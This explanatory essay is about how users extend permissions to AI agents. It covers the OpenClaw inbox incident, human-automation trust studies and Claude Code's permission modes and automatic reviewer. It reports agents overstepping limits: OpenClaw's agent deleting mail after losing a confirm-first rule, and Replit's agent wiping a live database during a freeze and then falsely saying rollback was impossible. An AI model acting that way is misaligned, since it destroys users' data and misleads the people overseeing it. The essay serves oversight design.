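OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes such a mechanism for commands. A check on the user's computer lets a command run only if the policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, where required, the user approves it. In the strictest setting, OpenClaw asks the user about every command. By default, it blocks a command that needs approval if it cannot show the user a prompt. Compaction cannot remove this check because the check is not in the conversation.

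The feature existed at the time of the incident, since release notes from that week list fixes to it. But according to OpenClaw's later documentation, commands run without approval unless the user tightens the settings. If Yue's copy had the same default, the software allowed the agent to act unattended even though she had asked for confirm-each in her message.

Even an enforced check can allow too much. If the list of permitted commands includes a whole mail program, the agent may be able to delete mail as well as search it. Giving the agent view-only access to Gmail would be a firmer limit. The agent could then suggest deletions, and Yue would carry them out herself.

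After the incident, the agent wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that this file survives compaction, which makes it a better place for the rule than the chat. Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea, in which a small model picks out the user's rules and the software attaches them to every summary. It kept more than 90% of the rules, and in multiple-choice tests the agent's model chose the permitted action 93–96% of the time. That is a large improvement over compaction alone, but a rule in a memory file still works only if the model follows it. Adding the rule also makes the agent slightly different from the one Yue tested.

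Stop commands can have the same weakness. According to commenters cited by Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw had a hard-coded "stop" command, but Yue's messages were longer and did not halt the run. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact phrase "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The message must still contain only a recognised phrase. A user can check in a minute whether the stop command works from a phone, and should do so before the agent touches anything important.

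The start-up founder Jason Lemkin had a similar experience in July 2025, during a 12-day experiment with the coding agent from Replit, a company whose software lets people build apps by describing them. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the live database. It then told him, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced two changes that would restrict the agent through software instead of instructions. The company had started separating development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on an app could not reach its live data, and it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without changing anything.

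### Why the test record did not carry over

The upper bound from a clean record applies only to tasks drawn from the same source as the trials. Statisticians call such trials representative. Yue's were representative of tidying a small test inbox, which differed from the real one in several ways:

- **Volume.** The test inbox was small, while the real one was large enough to trigger compaction.
- **Variety.** A personal inbox that has built up over years is likely to contain tax documents, family mail and half-finished conversations, and a test inbox few of these.
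- **Length of run.** The agent was already working through other accounts when Yue added the real inbox, so earlier work may have taken up part of its context window.
- **Stakes.** The test messages were unimportant, and the real ones were personal.

Higher stakes make a failure more harmful without making it more likely. The other three differences can change the failure rate.

A longer run has more steps that can go wrong, which a user can allow for by measuring the error rate per step in short trials. It can also trigger compaction, which is harder to anticipate because it never happens in a short run. Yue could not have calculated from short runs how the agent would behave after compaction.

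The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a bound that is valid for short sessions can be far too low when conditions change. No deletions in 100 sessions before compaction would give a 95% upper bound of 3.0% on the deletion rate. However, the sessions were not fully independent, because they came from 20 random starting points, each continued with five different prompts. Twenty clean runs would give a bound of 13.9%. After compaction, the agent deleted mail in 30% of sessions.

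Suppose a share *w* of a user's real sessions are long enough to trigger compaction. The overall failure rate is

(1 − *w*) × *e*(short) + *w* × *e*(long)

Trials on a test inbox measure only *e*(short). If *e*(short) is close to zero, *e*(long) is 30% and one session in ten is long, the overall failure rate is about 3%. Ten trials drawn at random from the user's real sessions would give an unbiased estimate of that rate, but they would have only a 26% chance of including a failure and a 35% chance of including no long session. Ten deliberately long trials would have a 97% chance of including at least one failure.

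### Designing a better trial

At Mobile World Congress in Barcelona the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford asked how anyone could make sure that such systems had been "rigorously tested" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). A user with a single mailbox has several ways to test an agent, and they expose different problems.

**A shadow run** lets the agent work on real data and propose actions it cannot take. Yue's request was almost a shadow run, since she asked for suggestions and no action, but only her wording restricted the agent. With view-only access, the agent could have read the whole inbox, gone through compaction and attempted the same deletions, and the mail service would have refused them. Yue would have learned from a refused deletion that the agent was no longer waiting for approval, and from its proposed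 list how well it judged her real mail.

One shadow run may not be enough, because at the rate Wang and colleagues measured, a long run has only a 30% chance of including an attempted deletion. Reading the summary, which OpenClaw saves in the session transcript, would also help. In the experiment, the summary omitted the rule in 75% of sessions, so reading the summaries from two independent runs would reveal the omission about 94% of the time.

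A shadow run does not show what happens after the agent acts. During the run, the inbox never shrinks and nobody replies to a message. In live use, the agent may behave differently once the mail service starts rejecting its commands. A user who faces a list of 800 proposed deletions may also skim it. The trial carries some risk too, since a read-only agent can still leak private data.

**Deliberately hard cases** test conditions that ordinary use rarely produces. For example, OpenClaw's /compact command triggers compaction on demand. A user could give the agent a rule, fill the conversation with a few hundred harmless emails, run the command, write "continue" and see whether the agent still follows the rule. The conversation needs to be long because summaries of short ones usually keep the rule. Other hard cases might be an important message that looks like advertising, or two people with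 the same name.

These tests find only the problems the user thinks to look for, and someone who has never heard of compaction would not test it. Their failure rate also doesn't directly measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use. An agent that fails three hard cases in ten may fail far less often on a normal day, so the user should keep test results separate from the record of ordinary use.

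**A copy that the user can restore** lets the agent use its full powers without putting the original data at risk. The user copies the mailbox to a separate account, lets the agent delete from it, and compares the result with the original. This shows what the agent does when its commands succeed, including how far it goes before it stops. The copy protects the original only if the agent has no credentials for the original account. Restoring the data once before the trial is also worthwhile, because Lemkin did not know that his rollback would work until after the deletion.

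A copy of the inbox does not update, so the user cannot use it to test how the agent handles new mail or replies. Any email the agent sends from the copy is real, so the user has to block sending. Copying a private mailbox also creates a second place it can leak from.

**A small slice of the real account** makes the agent's mistakes real but limits how many messages they can affect. The user might forward one month's mail to a separate account, or have the software cap the agent at ten deletions a day. The software has to enforce the limit because the agent could also lose an instruction such as "Only touch this folder." A slice helps show whether the agent understands the user's preferences, since the user notices when a message they wanted is gone. A random selection of messages is better than the newest or tidiest ones, which may leave out the awkward cases.

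Testing on a slice of the inbox is least likely to reveal the kind of failure Yue had, because fifty messages may never fill the context window. A month of good results on small batches could have given her the same false confidence as the test inbox did. She could have avoided this by starting with shadow runs on the whole inbox and then letting the agent act on batches of 50, 500 and 5,000 messages, with a separate record for each size.

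## Experiments on how people extend and withdraw trust in automation

Yue says she trusted her agent too much because it had worked well for weeks. Engineers and psychologists have studied this kind of error since the 1980s, mostly in pilots and industrial plant operators. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) called it misuse, or relying on automation too much. The opposite error is disuse, or neglecting automation that would have helped. Letting an agent send mail before it can do so safely is misuse, and still checking every calendar entry after a thousand correct ones may be disuse.

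*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, separates trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and could hurt them. Reliance is a behavior. Someone who grants an agent a permission is relying on it, but may be doing so only because they are short of time.

### How trust falls and recovers after a fault

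In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operators could work its controls by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. They also rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. The plant sometimes developed a fault, which could be temporary or lasting.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with this plant. In the first, a fault lowered trust over several trials. Lee and See describe the change as exponential, with the largest drop straight away and smaller ones after it. In such a model, each trial closes a fixed share of the gap between current trust and the level of trust that the automation's current performance would support. If that share were 30%, 70% of the gap would remain after one trial and 17% after five. Trust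 therefore lags behind both declines and improvements in the automation's performance.

Even after the lag, trust did not fully recover. Lee and See suggest this may be because operators who had taken over by hand could no longer see how the controller would have performed. A user who switches an agent off after a mistake has the same problem. Demoting the agent to draft-only avoids this, because the user still sees what it would have sent.

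Trust alone did not predict who would use the automation. What mattered was trust minus self-confidence, so an operator who trusted a controller might still work by hand if they trusted themselves more. In simplified form, the model was

use now = *a* × use in the last trial + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

The first term represents habit, and the last represents personal bias, a tendency to favour or avoid automation whatever happened. The model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three controllers. In a later experiment, Lee found that these biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

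The model has no term for how well the automation performs, because performance affects use only by changing trust. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes a small body of later research with similar findings. When people can choose whether to switch automation on, their choice seems to depend on their trust and self-confidence, not on the automation's accuracy or the difficulty of the task.

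Operators also took control back more readily than they gave it up. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, looked at what people did before severe accidents in the plant. When a disturbance made manual control difficult, very few operators switched to automatic control, and the others continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible.

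Most people are confident they can write their own email, so on this model a bad reply could quickly lead them to take the task back. They may be more forgiving of mistakes on tax forms. Lee and See describe a similar pattern with a navigation aid for drivers, whose errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. But people are also worse at spotting mistakes in work they could not do themselves, so an agent may keep its permissions longest for the tasks its user is least able to check.

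The kind of fault affects trust, as well as the number of faults. In a 1996 study of a similar plant, Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's performance. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error. This is fairly sensible, because an operator can correct for a constant error. Similarly, an agent that always signs off emails too formally is easier to tolerate than one that occasionally copies in the wrong person.

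Distrust of one controller did not spread to others that worked independently of it, though it did spread between functions of the same component. This is weak support for keeping a separate record for each of an agent's action classes, because the plant's controllers were independent, whereas the same language model usually handles all of an agent's work. If the model misreads a date in an invitation, it may also misread one on an invoice, so a user who lowers their trust only in the agent's calendar work has probably not lowered it enough.

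Early experience can have a lasting effect on trust. In one study that Lee and See review, trust held up better when reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose. *Most people don't trust automation* reports a more extreme result from a later experiment. The automation's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, yet users' trust continued to drop.

In the original plant studies, Muir and Moray proposed that trust begins as faith in the machine, and that judgements about its dependability and predictability come later. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues, in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), repeated the procedure with undergraduates, they found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. This result concerns how trust develops and does not settle how it responds to faults.

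### Why steady performance makes failures easier to miss

People check automation less when they trust it. Muir and Moray found this in their plant, and Lee found that operators looked more often at controllers they distrusted. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) examined the consequences in a flight simulation, where participants had to notice when an automated system failed while they carried out other tasks. The automation was equally reliable throughout for some participants and varied in reliability for others.

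After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. The researchers called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether the reliability was constant or variable.

A user is nearly always doing something else while a personal agent works. The longer the agent performs steadily, the more of its failures the user is likely to miss, which can make the agent seem to improve. Suppose an agent consistently fails at 5% of its actions. If the user catches 80% of the failures in the first hundred actions and 30% in the next hundred, the record will show about four failures in the first hundred and one or two in the second. The second count is less reliable because the user missed more failures.

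People may not be able to tell whether they are prone to complacency. Lee and See report an experiment in which participants filled in a questionnaire meant to measure this tendency. With steadily reliable automation, those who scored high detected 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for the others, the reverse of what the questionnaire should have predicted. A user's sense of how careful they are is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the share of failures they catch.

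Missing some failures is not necessarily irrational. Moray later argued that operators may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure, in which case it is best to check reliable automation less often. But this works only if the operator has a good estimate of the failure rate. A user who checks less often because they have seen no failures will also miss more of them, so their clean record does not give them a good estimate.

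### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Complacency helps explain why people promote an agent too early. Research on forecasting shows how they can also withdraw trust too readily. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants watched a statistical algorithm make predictions, a human make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future predictions or the human's.

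People who had seen an algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it than people who had not, and less likely to choose it over a human forecaster who performed worse. This was true even of participants who had watched the algorithm beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Other studies have found people willing to follow algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible if people begin with high expectations and react strongly when an algorithm falls short. Lee and See cite an earlier study in which people who expected automation to be perfect stopped using it when it turned out not to be. This pattern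 would be a problem for a personal agent, because its user might grant it too much at first and then too little.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants chose between using their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, with pay that depended on accuracy. They were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and made better forecasts as a result. Even very small adjustments were enough, and allowing larger ones made little further difference.

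These studies suggest that someone who has demoted an agent too sharply may be willing to use it again if they can edit its drafts or cancel its messages before they are sent. However, the algorithm in these studies was better than the people using it, so anything that increased its use also improved the results. Nobody has shown that an agent handles a particular user's mailbox better than the user does. A settings page with a few adjustable limits could make an unreliable agent more acceptable without making it safer.

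### How small samples hide rare failures

A clean record can mislead even a user who pays full attention and has no feelings about algorithms. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) gave 100 students six choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others learned about the gambles by pressing two on-screen buttons, one for each gamble, and each press showed one outcome. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted, and typically stopped after about 15 presses in total.

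One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling. The samplers behaved as though the rare loss was less likely than it was, which psychologists call underweighting.

Much of the effect comes from sample size. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, in which case the gamble looks safe. Hertwig and colleagues also found that later draws predicted people's choices better than earlier ones did, so an early loss could have little influence on the choice.

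The same arithmetic applies to ten trial runs. For an agent that fails 5% of the time, the possible records are these:

| Failures in ten runs | Chance of this record | Failure rate in the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 0% |
| One | 31.5% | 10% |
| Two or more | 8.6% | 20% or more |

An agent that fails 5% of the time averages half a failure in ten runs, so no single record of ten runs can show its true failure rate. Out of a thousand users who each watch ten runs, about 600 would see no failures and be tempted to promote the agent. The other 400 or so would see at least one failure, which suggests a rate at least twice the true one. If they all took their own ten runs at face value, the first group would trust the agent too much and the second would trust it too little.

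Aversion to an algorithm that has erred, and a tendency to give recent events more weight, would make the second group react even more strongly. If a user starts with a uniform prior, as in the earlier calculations, one failure should roughly double the failure rate they expect, however long the clean record was.

| Clean runs before the failure | Expected failure rate before | Expected failure rate after |
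|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.9% |

A sharp loss of trust after one failure may be about right when an agent's record is short, even if it is too sharp when the record is long. If the agent fails after ten clean runs, a user who tolerates a 5% failure rate has good reason to demote it, or rather had no good reason to promote it. If it fails after a hundred, the same user could leave its permissions unchanged, because one failure in 101 runs still gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 4.6% on the failure rate.

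Counting failures treats them all alike, but the details of a single failure sometimes matter more than the count. When Yue's agent began trashing her mail, she learned that the instruction to wait was not stopping it. That would have justified demoting the agent no matter how many good weeks had come before.

### Permission choices when an agent asks for too much

The plant and forecasting studies predate AI agents, and their participants did not have to decide who could see personal data such as their passport number. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine that they were training a personal assistant, and 203 gave valid responses. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, choosing to share always, share this time, refuse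 this time or refuse always. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need.

People were warier of requests that included unnecessary data. For correct requests, 17.2% of people never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% for requests with this mistake. The percentage who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2%.

Wu and colleagues compared requests with and without a mistake, not a person's choices before and after one, so the study can't show how one mistake affects the next permission. There were 15 correct requests and only five faulty ones, so people had fewer chances to choose "always share" on faulty requests, which could account for some of the rise. The result for "never share" is more convincing, because more people chose it at least once on faulty requests despite having fewer opportunities.

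The participants granted too much access more often than too little. Nobody made the appropriate choice for every item of data, and 97.0% shared at least one item the task did not require. When people thought an unnecessary item was necessary, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. Every question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much data.

Choices also varied with the subject. On average, people chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but 22.2% of those about finance. Most participants either allowed or refused every entertainment request, while fewer than half were this consistent about finance, travel or shopping. A user's past answers are therefore a better guide to their next answer about entertainment than to their next answer about finance.

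Wu and colleagues used these patterns to build a system that predicts a person's permission choices from their own history and the choices of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when its confidence was high. Such predictions are useful for reducing the number of prompts, but users in this study often chose to share data they did not need to share, and a system that copied their choices perfectly would share it too.

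### Why repeated approval is not a stable preference

Predicting permissions from past approvals also assumes that people gave those approvals deliberately. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the agents they used at work, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Many of the factors participants weighed were sensible. Nearly all (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access, and about four in five were more willing to grant a permission if it had clear bounds or the agent worked in an isolated environment. If a permission fit the task poorly, 67.3% were less likely to grant it. Most participants would never grant certain permissions, including access to sensitive data (61.7%) and administrator rights (56.1%).

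They were less careful about individual requests. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the real figure is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read anything.

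A user who clicks "approve" may want the agent to take that kind of action in future, or may just be tired or late for a meeting. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as evidence of a lasting preference. They cite Claude Code, a coding agent whose users approve 93% of permission prompts. If users reject only bad actions, a 7% rejection rate could come from an agent that fails about 9% of the time and a reviewer who catches 80% of its failures, or from an agent that fails 35% of the time and a reviewer who catches 20%.

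Refusals are hard to interpret too. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee thought the agent had found a way around the refusals, and could not tell whether the new approach respected them. Salerno and colleagues point out that "deny" does not show whether the user wants to forbid one command or rule out a whole way of doing the task. If the software logs only the rejected command, the agent may build up a clean record using another command that does the same thing.

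### Rules that users write in advance

If hurried approvals are unreliable, users might do better to decide beforehand what to allow. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised the same scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Some approved or rejected all 18 actions themselves. Others had an automatic reviewer, which allowed eight harmless actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. The rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four action classes before the day began.

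| | Approve every action | Automatic reviewer | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. The adjusted gap was 20.1 percentage points compared with approving each action and 14.5 compared with the automatic reviewer. Only the larger gap remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

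Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and they usually said yes when the agent asked. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Uncertainty about what the rules would cover explains part of this. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples from each class, and those who gave different answers usually set the rule to "ask". That is reasonable, since a rule about spending money could cover both the airport ride they had requested and a lounge pass they had not. But even when people had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, they set the matching rule only half the time.

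Participants also didn't always stick to their earlier answers. In 56 cases, the agent asked permission for an example action to which the participant had said "never" before the day began. Participants approved 24 of these requests.

It is less clear why rule-writers approved so much more than the others. They saw a request only if they had chosen "ask", so anyone who had chosen "never" for reading private data was missing from the approval figures for those actions, which makes the rates hard to compare. This cannot explain the whole difference, because even with automatic blocks included, 60.4% of all overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel that whatever reaches them has already passed a check, but Yan's experiment did not test this.

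Some features of the study make its result less certain. Yan recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, although the gap was slightly larger among those who joined before then. The study also defined overreach strictly. All 31 rule-writers who received a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many may have welcomed the call, but the table would still count blocking it as a success.

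People also approved requests that were harder to defend. The rule-writers agreed to let the agent read private messages in 17 of 23 cases and permanently delete an old work timesheet in 17 of 29. They still felt as much in control as everyone else.

These blocking rates can serve as rough catch rates for the records described earlier. Ten approvals in a row from someone who catches 59.6% of bad actions rule out only failure rates above about 43%. At the rule-writers' rate of 39.6%, the limit is about 65%. The automatic reviewer correctly flagged every overreaching action, but nearly half still went through because a person had the final decision and approved them.

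### Plant operators, paid participants and people with their own accounts

None of the participants in these experiments risked their own mail or money. Yan's participants received $10 for about 11 minutes with a simulation, and Wu and colleagues' participants earned $4.20 for answering questions about an imaginary assistant. Someone whose own bank account is connected may read a payment request more carefully. Lee and See warn that laboratory findings about trust may not apply to places where people have worked with the same automation, and with each other, for years.

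Higher stakes do not seem to remove complacency, though. Lee and See report that the flight-simulation experiments produced the same findings when repeated with highly experienced pilots and infrequent faults. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Lee and See also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which had a professional crew. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

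Disuse also occurs outside the laboratory, even among people with money at stake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting even though the firms that did made fewer errors. The algorithms may not have caused the better forecasts, since well-run firms may be more likely to adopt them.

The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study most resemble people managing their own accounts, because they described tools they used every day for work that mattered to them. But they volunteered through professional networks and social media, and were probably more cautious about personal data than most users of consumer agents. In the survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which anyone who connects Muse or Dots to a mailbox has already done.

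At home, people also get less feedback on an agent's mistakes, which probably makes misuse more likely. In the pasteurisation plant, a fault showed up in the controls within minutes, but a badly judged email may get no reply, and its sender may never learn why. An unnoticed failure doesn't reduce trust, so a user may keep an agent at too high a stage for months and then demote it abruptly when one mistake comes to light.

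## Claude Code: from approving each command to automatic review

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. It reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer, and each user decides how much of this it may do without asking. It is the best-documented product in which individuals choose an agent's stage, and most users are doing their own work, unlike the participants in many of the experiments above. Until August 2026, it asked new users before nearly every change or command, but a second model now does most of the approving.

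### Moving between permission modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the modes, five of which roughly match the stages used here.

| Mode | What runs without the user's approval | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the automatic reviewer allows | Read-only, plus a written plan |
| Manual | Reading | Confirm-each |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | Act within limits |
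| Auto | Whatever the user's rules and the automatic reviewer allow | Act within limits |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | Act unattended |

A sixth mode, meant for scripts, refuses any action that would otherwise need approval. The "accept edits" mode covers more than edits, including commands that delete and move files. Auto mode fits its stage only loosely, because a model judges where many of the limits lie.

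Changing modes takes one or two key presses. In a terminal, Shift+Tab moves the session from auto to manual, then to accept edits, then to plan. A user can also switch to auto mode while approving something else. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, one possible answer is "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and the first option for approving a plan normally starts auto mode.

Bypass is harder to turn on because the user has to enable it when starting the session and accept a warning the first time. Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. A project's settings file can't turn it on, so a programmer who downloads a stranger's code doesn't risk that code giving the agent unrestricted permission. Users can also write "deny" rules, which block particular commands in every mode, including bypass.

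### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

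These percentages have different units. A session can contain many turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Each turn can contain many actions, and a longer turn gives the user more chances to step in. If beginners' turns averaged 10 actions and experienced users' turns averaged 20, the rate per action would fall slightly, from 0.5% to 0.45%, even though the rate per turn rose from 5% to 9%.

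Anthropic thinks the pattern suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". On this reading, experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. Usage data from Anthropic's own staff gives this some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded.

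Interruptions are also a rough measure of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. A beginner who approves each command can reject one at the prompt without interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat when users stop approving each command, even if they paid no more attention than before.

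The rise in automatic approval could also occur because users who approve automatically are more likely to keep using the product. Suppose one new user in five always approves everything automatically and the other four never do. If the automatic approvers are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will account for 40% of the sessions at that point. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it came out in February had averaged about five a day. These people are unlikely to be typical of everyone who tried the product.

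Tasks may have changed too. In other software built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, whether or not the agent deserves more trust. Since Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, some people who switched may also have wanted automatic approval all along and taken a while to find the setting.

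Fatigue has better support. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. The analysis compared reviewers with their own earlier behaviour, so the shift is less likely to be explained by dissatisfied people leaving. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. This looks like habituation, although size is a crude measure of difficulty, and reviewers who had learned which agent code to trust would also comment less.

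*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, actions had been approved automatically. Some users had turned prompts off, knowing the risk, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. Reports of problems can't show how often automatic approval causes them, but they show that some people choose it without having come to trust the agent.

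Permission settings are cruder than one would expect if users were extending trust based on how well each kind of action had gone. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Rules that allowed any command accounted for 5%, and rules that allowed a whole programming language, such as Python, accounted for another 43%. A Python command can add up a column of figures or erase a folder, so allowing them all hardly defines a class of action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

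### Commands approved and plans rejected

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

An approval rate of 97% for commands isn't alarming on its own, because most of them are probably harmless. But users reject plans far more often, which suggests they give command prompts less thought. Rejecting a plan may be a milder response than rejecting a command, though, because the button reads "No, keep planning" and the user then tells Claude what to change. Many of the 39% of plans that users rejected were probably sent back for revision.

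Plans are also easier to judge than individual commands. A plan describes the whole task before any edits begin. Command prompts interrupt the work dozens or hundreds of times a day and show a command's text but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

Salerno and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which developers described four kinds of oversight: setting controls beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. The plan figures suggest that users give more attention to joint planning than to approving single commands. Joint planning can't replace a check on the commands, though, because a user may approve a sensible plan to remove old files and the agent may then pick the wrong ones.

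### The planted command

To find out how many bad commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

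The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's counts of where they disagreed allow a full breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A hurried human is a poor backup for auto mode. The testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, hardly better than auto mode alone.

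Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the complacency found in earlier experiments, but each session had only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since more than four in five testers approved the command even early on.

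People who approved each action in Yan's study did much better, blocking 59.6% of overreaching actions, but more than a third of the actions they saw were overreaching. Users of a reliable agent will see long runs of good actions, which make a bad one harder to notice.

These catch rates considerably change the earlier break-even calculation, which assumed that the reviewer caught 80% of failures and spent 30 seconds, worth $0.25, on each action.

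| Reviewer | Catch rate | Failure rate above which review pays, $20 loss | The same, $400 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | 80% | 1.6% | 0.08% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 7.4% | 0.37% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 9.2% | 0.46% |
| Testers after 50 prompts | 5% | 25% | 1.25% |

A person who glances at the prompt for three seconds takes a tenth of the time, so the rates in the lower rows are divided by ten.

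An automatic reviewer gives the user an alternative to no review. If 1% of an agent's commands were bad, 10,000 commands would include 100 bad ones. The average tester would let through 86 of them, and auto mode would let through 11. If a failure cost $400, adding the tester's approval on top of auto mode would be worthwhile only if the agent failed more than 11% of the time. Adding a careful person who caught 80% of what auto mode missed would be worthwhile at any failure rate above 0.7%.

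Catch rates this low also make a clean record very weak evidence that an agent is reliable. At a 13.6% catch rate, a user who tolerates a 5% failure rate needs about 440 approvals in a row before trusting the agent, compared with 59 if they caught every failure.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode checks each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic describes in its current documentation. With a few exceptions, it works like this:

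1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run. Very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python command, don't count while auto mode is on.
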